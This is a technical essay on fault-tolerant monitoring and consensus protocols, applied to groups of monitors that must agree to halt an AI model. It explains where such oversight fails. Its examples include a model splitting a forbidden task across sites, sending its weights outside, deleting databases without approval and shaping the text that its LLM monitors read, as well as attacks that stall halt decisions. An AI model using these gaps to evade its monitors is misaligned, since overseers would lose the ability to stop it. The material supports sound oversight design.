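A common way to combine verdicts is to act as soon as one monitor reports "false". In 2014, Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers proved in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* that this rule cannot handle some properties. Suppose the model may delete a database only if somebody has approved the deletion. Monitor A sees the deletion, B sees the approval and C sees neither. A and C compare what they saw but hear nothing from B. If B has crashed, the record contains a deletion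 without an approval, so A or C must report "false". But B may only be slow, in which case its report of the approval arrives after the "false" verdict, and the verdict is wrong because the full record is legal.

### What two verdicts can handle

The problem in this example is that part of a legal record can look illegal. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers proved in *Locality and checkability in wait-free computing* that two verdicts and the rule "one false is enough" work exactly when every part of a legal record is also legal.

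Each monitor writes its fragment to the shared memory, reads everything there and reports "true" if what it has read is legal and "false" otherwise. If the whole record is legal, every part of it is too, so no monitor reports "false". If the whole record is illegal, the last monitor to write its fragment reads every fragment and reports "false".

A spending limit is a property of this kind. Suppose the model may spend at most $10,000 in total, and A sees $6,000 of spending while B sees another $5,000. Neither amount alone exceeds the limit, but whichever monitor writes last will read both amounts and report the violation. As with a count of halt votes, more information cannot overturn this conclusion.

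Even a cleverer combining rule could not make two verdicts work for the deletion example if the model has at least two databases. Suppose only A and B take part, and the two verdicts are red and green. A has seen the deletion of database 1, which is illegal on its own, and B has seen an approval, which is legal on its own. A and B must therefore give different verdicts when each works alone, say red for A and green for B.

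If both take part, each monitor may have read only its own fragment or both fragments. We can put the four possible views in a row:

1. A has read only its own fragment.
2. B has read both.
3. A has read both.
4. B has read only its own.

Any two neighbouring views can occur in the same run. The row starts with red and ends with green, so two neighbours must differ somewhere, and some run produces one red verdict and one green. If B saw an approval for database 1, the record is legal, so this pair of verdicts has to mean "legal". But if B saw an approval for database 2, the record is illegal and, by the same argument, can produce the same pair, so no combining rule can be right in both cases. Further rounds of reading and writing make the row longer but don't change its ends, so the argument still applies.

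Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and colleagues (2016) use this argument in *Algorithms and Lower Bounds for the Number of Opinions in Wait-free RV* to show that checking the outcome of a consensus protocol requires three possible verdicts. In this version of consensus, all decisions must match and at least one process must have started with the chosen value. A monitor reports red if it has read two different decisions. If the decisions it has read match, it reports green if it has also read a matching starting value and orange if it has not. The record is legal if at least one monitor reports green and none reports red.

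### How many verdicts are enough

The number of verdicts depends on how often the answer can change as the record grows. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers define a property's alternation number as the length of the longest sequence of growing records that switches between legal and illegal at every step. For example, a record with an unapproved deletion is illegal, adding the approval makes it legal, and adding a second unapproved deletion makes it illegal again. Each step adds at least one monitor's fragment, so with n monitors the alternation number is at most n.

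Fraigniaud and colleagues prove two results about a property with alternation number q:

- At most q + 1 verdicts are needed, so n + 1 verdicts always suffice.
- For every q below n, some property needs at least q verdicts. For q = n, some property needs n + 1.

With three monitors, four verdicts are therefore always enough, and some properties need all four. These lower bounds assume that any number of monitors may crash. Fraigniaud and colleagues left open how many verdicts are needed when only a limited number of monitors can crash.

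One way to use only n + 1 verdicts is to have each monitor report a number. The monitor starts from an empty record, which we treat as legal, and considers adding the fragments it has read in every possible order. It reports the largest number of times the record could switch between legal and illegal along the way. The monitor that wrote last has read every fragment, so its number is at least as high as any other. The record is legal if the highest number is even.

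Suppose A has read only its own deletion and reports 1. B has read the deletion and the matching approval, so it reports 2. The highest number is even, and the record is legal. If C has seen a second, unapproved deletion and reads all three fragments, it reports 3, and the record is illegal.

This scheme is awkward for halting a model. If the switch acts on A's report of 1, it may stop the model needlessly, since B's report of 2 would overrule A's, but if it waits for B, it may wait forever. The result guarantees a correct answer only after every participating monitor has reported, but a one-way halt requires evidence that no later report can overrule.

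### Rules about sequences of events

*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extended these results in 2022 to linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences, such as "every request eventually gets an answer, and no answer comes before its request". A single monitor checking an unfinished run against such a rule often uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated.

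Four possible verdicts can be too few when two monitors, A and B, check a model that may send two requests. In one case, the model has sent the first request and received its answer. A has seen only the request and reads the memory before B writes, so A reports "presumably violated". B has also seen the answer and reports "presumably satisfied". In a second case, the model has also sent the second request, which nobody has answered. B has seen only the first request and its answer and reads the memory before A writes, so B reports "presumably satisfied". A has seen the second request, then reads B's fragment and reports "presumably violated". Each monitor gives the same verdict in both cases, although the rule currently holds only in the first.

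More communication doesn't solve this in general. For every even number q, Bonakdarpour and colleagues construct a rule with alternation number q that a group of more than q monitors cannot check using q or fewer verdicts. They also show that 2⌈q/2⌉ + 4 verdicts are enough to check any rule with alternation number q, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra verdicts express degrees of confidence that the rule holds or fails. The two-request rule has alternation number 4, so eight verdicts are enough.

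These results assume that the watched system doesn't change until the monitors finish judging its current state. That assumption could hold for an agent that waits for clearance before each action, but most deployed models keep running while monitors examine them.

### The order of events at different sites

In *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) drop that assumption and find a much stricter limit. Asynchronous monitors cannot decide any property that depends on the real-time order of events at different processes, no matter how many verdicts they may use.

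Suppose an approval must come before the deletion it permits. Monitor A observes the approval in Dublin, and monitor B observes the deletion in Singapore. The approval happens a moment before the deletion in one run and a moment after it in another. The monitors can exchange messages before and after these events, but neither can observe exactly when the other's event happens. Both monitors can therefore pass through the same internal states in the two runs, in which case they must give the same verdicts, even though only the first run follows the rule.

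Monitors can decide a property only if rearranging a finite opening part of any legal history, while keeping each process's own events in order, always leaves the history legal. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that monitors can decide the property in every useful sense.

Castañeda and Rodríguez describe a partial remedy. Each process announces an operation before starting it and reads all the announcements after finishing. The monitors use these to build a history that the system could have produced, though it may differ from what happened. They may therefore report a violation in a legal run, but only with proof that the system can produce an illegal one. Such proof would probably be reason enough to pause a model. The method works for some ordering rules but not all.

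It may be easier to change the rule so that every deletion command has to include a signed approval. B can then check the command without knowing when anything happened in Dublin.

### How many monitors must see each event

The results so far allow monitors to crash but not to send false information. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of monitors that must witness each event for every working monitor to recover the complete record. In an asynchronous system with up to f faulty monitors (t in the paper's notation), that number is f + 1 for crash faults and 2f + 1 for Byzantine faults.

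If monitors fail only by crashing, each monitor sends its fragment to all the others and waits until it has n − f fragments, including its own. It misses at most f fragments, so if f + 1 monitors saw an event, at least one of the fragments it has contains that event. If only f monitors saw the event, they could all crash before sending anything, and the survivors could not know it had happened.

A compromised monitor can also hide real events and invent false ones. Suppose there are four monitors, A through D, with f = 1, and A and C see the model delete a database. C is compromised and leaves the deletion out of its report. B and D saw nothing, so their only report of the deletion comes from A.

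Now suppose that A is compromised and invented the deletion, while C is honest and has nothing to report. B and D receive the same messages as before. If they accept A's report, they record a false event in this case, but if they reject it, they lose a real event in the first case. Waiting doesn't help, because everyone has already reported. The other monitors therefore can't distinguish an event that only one honest monitor saw from an invented one, even if a compromised monitor also saw it.

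If three monitors witness an event, at least two of them are honest and will report it. An invented event can have only one report, from the compromised monitor. Under the protocol, a monitor therefore accepts an event if it saw the event itself or if two monitors have reported it. It rejects an event if the reports received plus the monitors not yet heard from total fewer than two. It finishes once it has at least three fragments and has accepted or rejected every event mentioned in them.

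Suppose C falsely reports a deletion and B's fragment is late. D has one report of the deletion and waits because B's fragment might contain a second. When B's fragment arrives without the deletion, D rejects C's report. If a real event had only two witnesses and the compromised one never sent its fragment, D could wait forever for a second report.

If each event needs three witnesses and there are only three monitors, every monitor has to see every event. With a fourth monitor, each event can go unseen by one of them. The witnesses should also be in different places, since monitors in the same data centre may fail together, losing the only reports of an event.

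Hiding real reports can do damage even when no one fabricates any. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a security analysis of Chainlink, a network that supplies blockchains with outside data such as prices. Chainlink's rotating leader chooses which observations go into a report. According to the analysis, a compromised leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47 percent without leaving a detectable trace. A system in which one monitor compiles the record for the others might have a similar weakness.

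### When an outsider can trust a verdict

A switch or human auditor that receives only the monitors' verdicts needs f + 1 matching verdicts, for the same reason that a halt needs at least f + 1 votes. Tolerating one compromised monitor therefore requires three witnesses for every event and two matching verdicts about the record.

Rodríguez and colleagues consider properties, including agreement in consensus, for which an event missing from a monitor's record could always reveal a violation. An honest monitor therefore cannot report "legal" until it knows that its record is complete. It can report "illegal" earlier if the record contains two contradictory final decisions, because no missing event could make that record legal. The proof of their theorem about verdicts requires the complete record in both cases, but by their own definition of a violation, "illegal" doesn't require it.

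### Limits that remain without consensus

None of this requires the monitors to solve consensus. If enough monitors witness each event, they can recover the record even in an asynchronous system, so the FLP theorem doesn't rule it out. With too few witnesses, recovery is impossible because the monitors lack the information to tell a real event from an invented one. The example with A, B, C and D involved no delays, so faster messages or reliable time-outs would not have helped B and D.

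Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that the limit on ordering also holds when the monitors share memory operations powerful enough to solve consensus. But two verdicts would then be enough. Bonakdarpour and colleagues explain that monitors able to solve consensus can agree on one combined record, which each can then judge for itself.

A one-way halt avoids the FLP theorem, but each monitor's vote still depends on what that monitor has seen. Suppose the model divides a harmful task among three sites so that each part looks harmless. Monitors A, B and C each see only one part, so none has a reason to vote for a halt, and the model keeps running even though the halting protocol works correctly.

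### What one monitor can establish alone

A monitor can establish a violation by itself if the part of the system it sees contains the whole violation and nothing elsewhere could excuse it. Establishing other kinds of harmful behaviour requires combining records from more than one monitor.

| Claim about the model | Can one monitor with a partial view establish it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
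| It sent its own weights to an outside server, which is always forbidden | yes, if it saw the transfer | nothing |
| It exceeded a spending limit across several sites | only if the spending it saw exceeds the limit | the amounts from other sites |
| It divided a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts | no, unless it saw enough of the parts | the fragments containing the other parts |
| It deleted a database that nobody had approved for deletion | no, because another monitor may have seen an approval | a complete record of approvals |
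| It deleted a database before the approval arrived | no | information about the order of events |
| It has broken none of these rules | no | the complete record |

Even in the first row, a switch that must tolerate a compromised monitor needs either a second matching verdict or evidence that the switch can check. For example, if each site signs its log entries, a monitor can forward the signed entry for the transfer as evidence.

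Signatures don't help with an entry that nobody forwards. Suppose B and C saw the transfer, but C is compromised and hides the entry, while B's message is slow. A and D have heard from everyone except B, and they can't wait indefinitely because B might be the faulty monitor. If they conclude the record is complete, they miss the transfer. In an asynchronous system, signed entries can let one honest monitor prove a violation, but showing that the model has broken no rule still requires three witnesses for every event.

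## Randomised agreement

Some designs need consensus, such as one in which every site must have the same final yes or no before an agent deletes a database. The FLP theorem rules out a guaranteed decision only for deterministic protocols. Monitors that flip coins can reach a decision with probability 1, which is almost as good as a guarantee.

Random network delays might have a similar effect, but relying on them requires assumptions about the outside world that may not hold in practice, as Aspnes points out in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*. Designers can more easily control coin flips made inside the monitors.

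### Ben-Or's protocol

Ben-Or gave the first protocol of this kind in *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983). It tolerates crashes as long as a majority of the monitors keep working (f < n/2). If it had to tolerate half of them crashing, each half of a divided network would have to be able to decide alone, and the halves could disagree.

Each monitor has a current preference, which at first is its own verdict. The protocol runs in numbered rounds, and a monitor saves any message that belongs to a round it has not reached yet. Each round has three steps:

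1. **Report.** The monitor sends its preference to every monitor, including itself, and waits for n − f reports.
2. **Propose.** If more than n/2 of the reports have the same value, the monitor proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends "?". It then waits for n − f proposals, counting each "?" as one.
3. **Decide, adopt or flip.** If at least f + 1 proposals name the same value, the monitor decides on it and keeps it as its preference. If at least one proposal names a value, but fewer than f + 1 do, the monitor adopts that value without deciding. If all of them are "?", it flips a fair coin to choose its next preference.

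With three monitors and f = 1, each monitor waits for two reports and proposes a value only if they match. It then waits for two proposals and decides only if both proposals contain a value.

A monitor that has decided must not simply stop sending messages, because the others may still need them. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2012) has the monitor send its decision to everyone and then stop. Any monitor that receives the decision forwards it, decides the same way and stops too, much as switches forward halt votes in the one-way halt.

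### A split vote among A, B and C

Suppose A and B start with "halt" and C starts with "continue". The table shows one possible run, in which each monitor counts its own message and the first one to arrive from another monitor.

| Round | Monitor | Preference | Reports counted | Proposal | Proposals counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | halt | A, B | halt | A: halt, B: ? | adopts halt |
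| 1 | B | halt | B, C | ? | B: ?, C: ? | flips a coin: continue |
| 1 | C | continue | C, A | ? | C: ?, A: halt | adopts halt |
| 2 | A | halt | A, C | halt | A: halt, C: halt | decides halt |
| 2 | B | continue | B, A | ? | B: ?, A: halt | adopts halt |
| 2 | C | halt | C, A | halt | C: halt, B: ? | adopts halt |

All three monitors start round 3 with "halt", so B and C decide "halt" in that round. If B's coin had landed on "halt" in round 1, every monitor would have decided a round earlier.

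The same votes can end in "continue". If B's report reaches A late in round 1, A counts C's report instead and sees a split. All three monitors then send "?" and flip coins. With probability 1/8 all three coins give "continue", and the monitors decide "continue" in round 2, although two of them voted to halt. This is valid for consensus because C started with "continue". But it breaks the rule that any two monitors can stop the model, so Ben-Or's protocol is a poor substitute for counting halt votes.

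### Why agreement does not depend on the coins

The coins affect which value the monitors choose and how long they take, but they cannot make two monitors decide differently.

If one monitor proposes "halt" in a round, no other monitor can propose "continue" in that round. A monitor can propose a value only if a majority of monitors reported it. Any two majorities share at least one monitor, and that monitor sent everyone the same report.

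Suppose A decides "halt" because it received f + 1 proposals for "halt". Every other monitor waits for n − f proposals, so it misses at most f and receives at least one for "halt". It therefore adopts "halt" and does not flip a coin. Every monitor that reaches the next round starts it with "halt" and decides "halt" in that round.

A monitor flips its coin only in a round in which no monitor can have decided, so no two monitors can decide differently, even if an attacker chooses every coin result. *Failure Detection and Randomization* (Aguilera and Toueg, 2003) proves this for an extended version of the protocol, which uses crash reports to decide quickly and falls back on coins when those reports are wrong.

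### The endless run that remains

A randomised protocol must still have a possible run that never reaches a decision. If every run reached one, a designer could fix the result of each coin flip in advance and get a deterministic protocol that always reaches a decision, which the FLP theorem rules out.

One such run can arise when two monitors prefer one value and the third prefers the other. The scheduler can make each monitor count one report of each kind, so all three flip coins. If the coins match, which happens with probability 1/4, the monitors decide in the next round. Otherwise there is a new two-to-one split, and the scheduler does the same again. The probability that the coins fail to match r times in a row is (3/4)^r, which approaches zero as r grows, so the endless run has probability zero.

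Aspnes explains why the same relaxation would not be acceptable for agreement. Two contradictory decisions would occur after finitely many steps, and so finitely many coin flips. Each finite sequence of flips has a probability above zero, so a protocol that could break agreement would sometimes do so.

### From rounds to a deadline

A scheduler that reacts to the coins can delay a decision for longer. It can let A flip first, then use the result to choose which messages B and C count. Ben-Or stated that the protocol works against a scheduler that has complete information about the system, but the published proofs assumed fewer crashes or a scheduler with less information until Aguilera and Toueg gave a full proof.

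Aguilera and Toueg group the rounds in pairs, starting with round 2, and show that in every pair some series of coin results produces agreement despite the scheduler. Suppose a majority of monitors has already entered the first round of the pair with the same value when the first monitor finishes counting proposals. Then that is the only value any monitor can adopt, and the monitors end the round in agreement if every coin also gives that value.

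If there is no such majority yet, the scheduler can still influence which value the slower monitors adopt, so the argument needs both rounds. Suppose every coin in the first round gives "halt". Let T be the moment when the first monitor finishes counting proposals in the second round.

- If a majority entered the second round with "halt" by T, then "halt" is the only value anyone can adopt in that round, and further coins for "halt" complete the agreement.
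- If not, at least one monitor entered with "continue". No coin gave it that value, so it must have adopted it from a proposal. Nobody can then adopt "halt" in the first round, and from T onwards coins for "continue" bring every monitor to "continue" by the end of the pair.

A pair of rounds involves at most 2n coin flips, so the right series comes up with probability at least 1/2^(2n). For n = 3 this is 1/64, so the chance that the monitors are still undecided after m pairs and one further round is at most (63/64)^m. The table compares this bound with the figures for the simpler scheduler that only splits the reports.

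| Chance of no decision | Rounds needed under the proven bound | Rounds needed against the simpler scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 92 | 4 |
| below 1% | 588 | 18 |
| below one in a million | 1,758 | 50 |

The proven bound assumes the worst possible scheduler and is probably too high even for that case. Ordinary runs are much shorter. Brooker, in *Distributed Consensus*, simulated 100,000 runs with five processes and one possible crash and found the number of rounds "surprisingly low". Many runs can finish in the first round.

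These figures do not set a time limit, because a round lasts until enough messages have arrived, which can take any finite period in an asynchronous system. If every round took half a second, 588 rounds would take about five minutes, but a single round could take an hour. A company that must stop a model within 35 seconds therefore cannot guarantee this with coin flips alone, however favourable the probabilities are. It needs an assumption about how fast messages travel, or a switch that acts without waiting for the monitors.

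### What the scheduler knows

The scheduler in this proof can read every message, inspect every monitor's memory, see every past coin flip and use unlimited computing power. It cannot predict future flips, and the usual limits on crashes and message delivery still apply.

A weak scheduler knows less and may, for example, have to choose the next delivery without seeing what the messages contain. Aspnes considers the strong version too pessimistic for many practical purposes, because natural delays are unlikely to depend on the coins in such a harmful way. That reasoning does not cover deliberate attacks. An attacker who controls only the network and sees encrypted traffic is probably closer to the weak scheduler, but one who has broken into a monitor can read whatever that monitor receives.

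Even without an adversarial scheduler, agreement by independent coin flips slows as the group grows. If all n monitors flip, the chance that all their coins match is 2/2^n, which is 1 in 4 for three monitors, 1 in 512 for ten and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. The expected number of rounds can therefore grow exponentially with n.

However, Ben-Or found that the expected number of rounds stays constant if f is at most about the square root of n. When many monitors flip coins, one side usually leads by roughly the square root of their number, so if only a few reports can go missing, every monitor is reasonably likely to see the same majority. For three to five monitors, neither result matters much because independent coins are fast enough.

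### Shared coins

Larger groups can use a shared coin, which gives all the monitors the same random value. The attacker must not be able to predict that value. *Subcubic Coin Tossing in Asynchrony without PKI* (2026) includes this condition in its definition.

*Randomized Byzantine Generals* (Rabin, 1983) described the first protocol built on a common coin. Beforehand, a trusted dealer generates a list of random bits and divides each into n pieces, one for each process. Any f + 1 pieces reveal the bit, while f pieces reveal nothing about it. The dealer signs the pieces so that a compromised process cannot forge one.

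In each round, every process requests the others' current values, waits for n − f answers, and records the most common value and its count. It releases its piece of the next coin only after recording these. The process then adopts the most common value if its count is at least n/2 when the coin shows 0, or at least n − 2f when it shows 1. Otherwise, it adopts the default "system faulty", which monitors could treat as a vote to halt.

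With a single fixed threshold, compromised processes could push some counts just above it and others just below. With two thresholds, they must send their messages before the coin reveals which one applies. Rabin proves that in every round at least one of the two coin results brings all the working processes to the same value if f is less than n/10. They agree after two rounds on average and need about two more to establish that they have agreed. The total does not depend on n or f.

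Rabin also gives a version that stops after a fixed number of rounds, R, but leaves the processes in disagreement with probability at most 1/2^R. For R = 20, this is less than one in a million. Fixing the number of rounds still doesn't set a deadline, because a round has no maximum duration here either.

Rabin's dealer has to prepare enough coins for the life of the system. Later designs generate the coins with a threshold signature instead. Each monitor holds one share of a signing key and uses it to sign the round number. Once enough monitors have released their partial signatures, anyone can combine them into a full signature and use it as the coin. The full signature is the same whichever shares are used. One key setup is enough for any number of rounds.

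These coins rely on secrets that the scheduler cannot see. Shared coins are much slower against an attacker who can see everything. *Subcubic Coin Tossing in Asynchrony without PKI* cites one by Huang, Pettie and Zhu that tolerates faults in almost a third of the processes, but its delay grows roughly with the fourth power of n.

### A shared coin in the wrong protocol

Aguilera and Toueg prove that replacing the independent coins in Ben-Or's protocol with a perfect shared coin can prevent a decision forever when there are three monitors and one may crash, even though the change looks like an obvious improvement.

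Suppose A and B start a round with opposite preferences. The scheduler is holding C back in the previous round, where C can still end up with either value.

1. A and B count each other's reports, see a split and send "?".
2. A counts the two "?" messages and looks at the shared coin. Say it shows "halt".
3. The scheduler now lets C finish the previous round with the opposite value, "continue".
4. C and whichever of A and B preferred "continue" form a majority, so C proposes "continue". It then counts its own proposal and A's "?" and adopts "continue".
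5. A now prefers "halt" and C prefers "continue". B has not finished the round. The scheduler can show it two "?" messages, in which case B takes "halt" from the coin, or C's proposal, in which case B adopts "continue".

The next round begins in the same position, except that B is held back instead of C, and no later coin result can help. The scheduler depends on chance only in the first round, so it succeeds with probability at least 1/2 from a two-to-one start. The plan is unreliable with independent coins because B's coin may not match A's.

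The problem arises when at least a third of the monitors may crash, so four monitors with one possible crash are safe from it. Other protocols avoid it by fixing the value monitors may adopt in a round before anyone can see that round's coin. A weak scheduler cannot carry out the attack because it has no access to the coin's result.

### Versions for compromised monitors

Ben-Or's paper also contains a version for Byzantine faults, with higher thresholds so that compromised monitors cannot create a false majority. If up to f of the n monitors are compromised, a monitor proposes a value, and later decides on it, only after receiving more than (n + f)/2 matching messages. It adopts a value only after receiving at least f + 1 proposals for it. This version requires n to be greater than 5f, so at least six monitors are needed to tolerate one that is compromised. Ben-Or did not know whether a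 protocol could work with fewer.

Bracha's later protocol needs only n greater than 3f, or four monitors if one may be compromised, which is the minimum that Bracha and Toueg proved for any such protocol. Every vote goes through reliable broadcast, which prevents a compromised monitor from telling A "halt" and B "continue" but requires more messages. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Asynchronous BFT Consensus Made Wireless*, each round has three phases, and each phase requires n reliable broadcasts, so the number of messages grows with the cube of n. In a comparable protocol with a shared coin, the number grows only with the square of n, but each monitor has to do much heavier cryptographic computation.

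### HoneyBadgerBFT and its successors

Engineers long regarded asynchronous protocols as too slow to use. Miller, Xia and colleagues, in *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols*, set out to disprove this with HoneyBadgerBFT, a system that puts transactions in a common order and tolerates f compromised nodes out of at least 3f + 1. It works in batches:

1. Each node picks a random sample of the waiting transactions, encrypts it and sends it to the others by reliable broadcast.
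2. For each node's sample, all the nodes run a yes-or-no agreement on whether to include it, using a coin made from threshold signatures. They vote "no" on the remaining samples only after at least n − f have been accepted.
3. The nodes jointly decrypt the accepted samples and sort the transactions.

An attacker cannot selectively block a transaction, because nobody can read a sample until the nodes have accepted it. Each yes-or-no agreement takes a constant number of rounds on average, and the chance that it takes longer falls exponentially with the number of extra rounds.

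Miller and colleagues also tested PBFT, a protocol with time-outs, under a hostile scheduler. PBFT's nodes replace their leader when progress stops. The scheduler delayed messages whenever the leader was a working node and delivered them quickly whenever it was a crashed one. PBFT stopped making progress, whereas an asynchronous protocol could have made progress during every period of fast delivery.

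HoneyBadgerBFT handled more than 20,000 transactions a second with up to 40 nodes on ordinary cloud servers spread over five continents. However, a single batch could take almost six minutes with 104 nodes. The system also ran without adjustment over Tor, an anonymity network with slow and irregular connections, where messages took 12 seconds to arrive on average and one took 316 seconds.

Later systems are much quicker. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Falcon*, compared three of them on 16 nodes:

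| System | Time to confirm a transaction |
|---|---|
| HoneyBadgerBFT | 3.1 to 8.3 seconds |
| Dumbo | 1.3 to 3.9 seconds |
| Falcon | 0.3 to 0.7 seconds |

Falcon saves time by accepting a node's transactions immediately when the broadcast itself shows that enough other nodes have them. It runs the randomised agreement only for the rest.

*Mahi-Mahi* (Jovanovic, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2024) achieved a latency of less than one second at 100,000 transactions a second, and less than two seconds at 350,000, with 50 nodes around the world. Its coin chooses leaders only after the nodes have exchanged and voted on proposals, which is too late for a scheduler to single out the leaders' messages and delay them. The asynchronous version of *BlueBottle* (2025) also relies on a threshold coin, but uses 5f + 1 nodes instead of 3f + 1 to reach a decision sooner.

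These systems order large volumes of data, so a few monitors voting on one question should not need more time under similar conditions. At these speeds, consensus would use little of a 35-second allowance. But these figures come from networks operating normally, with most messages delivered promptly. An attacker who can slow the network could make any of these systems miss the deadline.

### Why a language model's sampling is not a coin

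A monitor built on a language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same evidence can give different verdicts. The FLP theorem still applies to such monitors, because it concerns the protocol, and the model's randomness normally comes before the protocol starts. Once A, B and C have reached their verdicts, those verdicts are fixed inputs to the protocol. If the rules for exchanging and counting votes are deterministic, the scheduler can still use those inputs to keep a split group undecided.

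A designer could instead ask the model for a new verdict whenever Ben-Or's protocol calls for a coin. But the protocol needs a source that gives each value with probability 1/2, independently of every other flip, and nothing ensures that a language model does this:

- **Bias.** A model that finds the evidence harmless may answer "continue" 99 times out of 100. If each monitor gives the less likely answer with probability 1/100, independently, the guaranteed chance of success in a pair of rounds falls from 1/64 to one in a trillion for n = 3. If one answer never occurs, the guarantee disappears.
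- **Dependence.** Three copies of the same model that read the same log tend to give the same answer. This may help, but it may also recreate the shared coin that a scheduler can exploit. Monitors that always stick to different answers are no better, since their preferences never converge. The watched model can also influence the answers, because it writes part of the text that the monitors read.
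- **Timing.** A monitor must flip only when every proposal it has counted is "?". Suppose A has decided "halt", and B and C have each seen one proposal for "halt". They must adopt it. If they ask their models again and both answer "continue", they will form a majority in the next round and decide "continue", contradicting A.

The first two faults can delay or prevent a decision, but they don't break agreement. The third can, even if the model's answers are perfectly random. The remedy is for the program around the model to follow the protocol's rules itself and, when they call for a coin flip, take one bit from the operating system's secure random number generator.

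## Partial synchrony and failure detectors

A designer can also keep the protocol deterministic and make an assumption about timing. According to Miller and colleagues, the vast majority of practical Byzantine protocols get around the FLP theorem this way. The assumption can be much weaker than a fixed limit on every delay.

### Two models of partial synchrony

Suppose a designer guesses that no message takes longer than two seconds and treats any monitor that exceeds this limit as crashed. If messages really take three seconds, the protocol soon counts every working monitor as crashed, and consensus requires nothing of crashed monitors. Dwork and colleagues wanted protocols that don't depend on such a guess, and they defined two models:

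- **Unknown bound.** Some limit on delays holds throughout the run, but the designer doesn't know it. The protocol must work whatever the limit turns out to be.
- **Eventual bound.** The designer knows the limit, but the network respects it only from some unknown moment on, called the global stabilisation time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

After that moment, the limit only has to hold long enough for the protocol to decide. If a protocol always decides within a minute of the network settling, a minute is enough.

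A protocol that solves consensus under an eventual bound never produces contradictory decisions, even on a network that never settles. Suppose A decided "halt" and B decided "continue". Both decisions would occur within a finite time, and the network could still settle afterwards. The protocol guarantees agreement in every run where the network eventually settles, so this contradiction is impossible.

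The table shows how many monitors consensus needs to tolerate f faulty ones. The last column restates the FLP theorem for deterministic protocols.

| Type of fault | Limits known | Partial synchrony | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number may fail | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any number may fail | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, no signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

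### How Paxos preserves agreement

Paxos, which Lamport (1998), in *The Part-Time Parliament*, presented as the procedure of an imaginary Greek parliament, handles crashes. Monitors make numbered proposals, and each proposal goes through two phases:

1. The proposer picks a new number and asks the others to promise to ignore all lower-numbered proposals. Each monitor that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any.
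2. If a majority promises, the proposer asks for acceptance of a value. It must use the value of the highest-numbered proposal reported to it and may choose freely only if nobody reported one. A monitor accepts unless it has since promised to ignore that number.

A value is final once a majority has accepted it in the same proposal. Suppose A and B accept "halt" in proposal 1, and A crashes before telling C. C prefers "continue" and starts proposal 2. It needs promises from two monitors, itself and one other, and with A down the other must be B. B reports that it accepted "halt", so C must propose "halt" too. Any two majorities share a member, so a later proposer always learns of a value that may already be final.

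None of this depends on time, so Paxos can still run forever. For example, A may obtain promises for proposal 1, but C obtains promises for proposal 2 before A's value arrives, so the others ignore proposal 1. A then tries again with proposal 3 and blocks C in the same way. Letting only one monitor, the leader, make proposals prevents this. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) points out that, by the FLP theorem, a reliable method of choosing the leader must use randomness or real time, such as time-outs. If the method fails and two monitors act as leader, they may delay the decision but cannot cause conflicting decisions.

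Paxos also lets a crashed monitor restart if it saved its promises and acceptances to disk before sending them. If B restarted without a record of accepting "halt", C could make "continue" final.

### A silent leader among four monitors

PBFT, the protocol by Castro and Liskov, applies the same idea to Byzantine faults. It needs 3f + 1 monitors, and each step requires the support of 2f + 1 of them. The period under one leader is called a view, and leadership passes from monitor to monitor in a fixed order.

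Suppose an agent asks monitors A, B, C and D for permission to delete a database, and the sites need a final yes or no. A leads the first view, but an attacker controls it and keeps it silent. Every message between the others takes 0.9 seconds, though no monitor knows this. The first timeout is two seconds.

Castro and Liskov describe an extra step for when participants may hold different values. The leader collects signed values from 2f + 1 participants (three verdicts in this example) and proposes the whole list. Every monitor then applies the same rule to the list. Here, the rule is to follow the majority, and B and C vote yes while D votes no.

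| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | B, C and D receive the request and start two-second timers. |
| 2.0 s | The timers expire. B, C and D leave A's view and ask to enter B's. |
| 2.9 s | Each has three requests to change view and starts another two-second timer. B begins to collect verdicts. |
| 4.7 s | B has three verdicts and sends its proposal. |
| 4.9 s | The timers expire before the proposal arrives. The monitors ask to enter C's view. |
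| 5.8 s | C takes over, and the monitors start four-second timers. |
| 7.6 s | C has three verdicts and sends its proposal. |
| 9.4 s | B, C and D each have proof that three monitors support the proposal. They send final confirmations. |
| 9.8 s | The timers expire half a second before the confirmations arrive. The monitors ask to enter D's view. |
| 10.7 s | D takes over and repeats C's proposal. The monitors start eight-second timers. |
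| 13.4 s | B, C and D each have three confirmations and decide "yes". |

B and C were honest leaders, but each needed 4.5 seconds for five successive messages, and the time-out was shorter than that. The time-out doubles with each failed view after B's, so it eventually becomes long enough, whatever the unknown delay is.

D, the new leader, voted no, but it has to repeat C's proposal. Otherwise it might collect a new list from A, B and D in which A changes its vote to no, and the result would be "no". With slightly different delays, B might already have received its three confirmations and decided "yes". To prevent this contradiction, each monitor's request to change view includes proof of any proposal that had reached the 9.4-second stage. At least one honest monitor belongs both to the three that confirmed a decision and to the three that change view, so the new leader receives that proof.

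A faulty leader can prevent a decision during its own view, but the next monitor in the order then takes over. One faulty monitor cannot force out an honest leader by complaining, because a change of leader requires more than f complaints.

### The exact guarantee

With at most f faulty monitors, a protocol of this kind gives the following guarantee:

- No two non-faulty monitors ever make different decisions, however slow the network is.
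- Once the network settles, every non-faulty monitor decides within a bounded time, provided that the network stays settled for that long.
- Before the network settles, the monitors may or may not decide.

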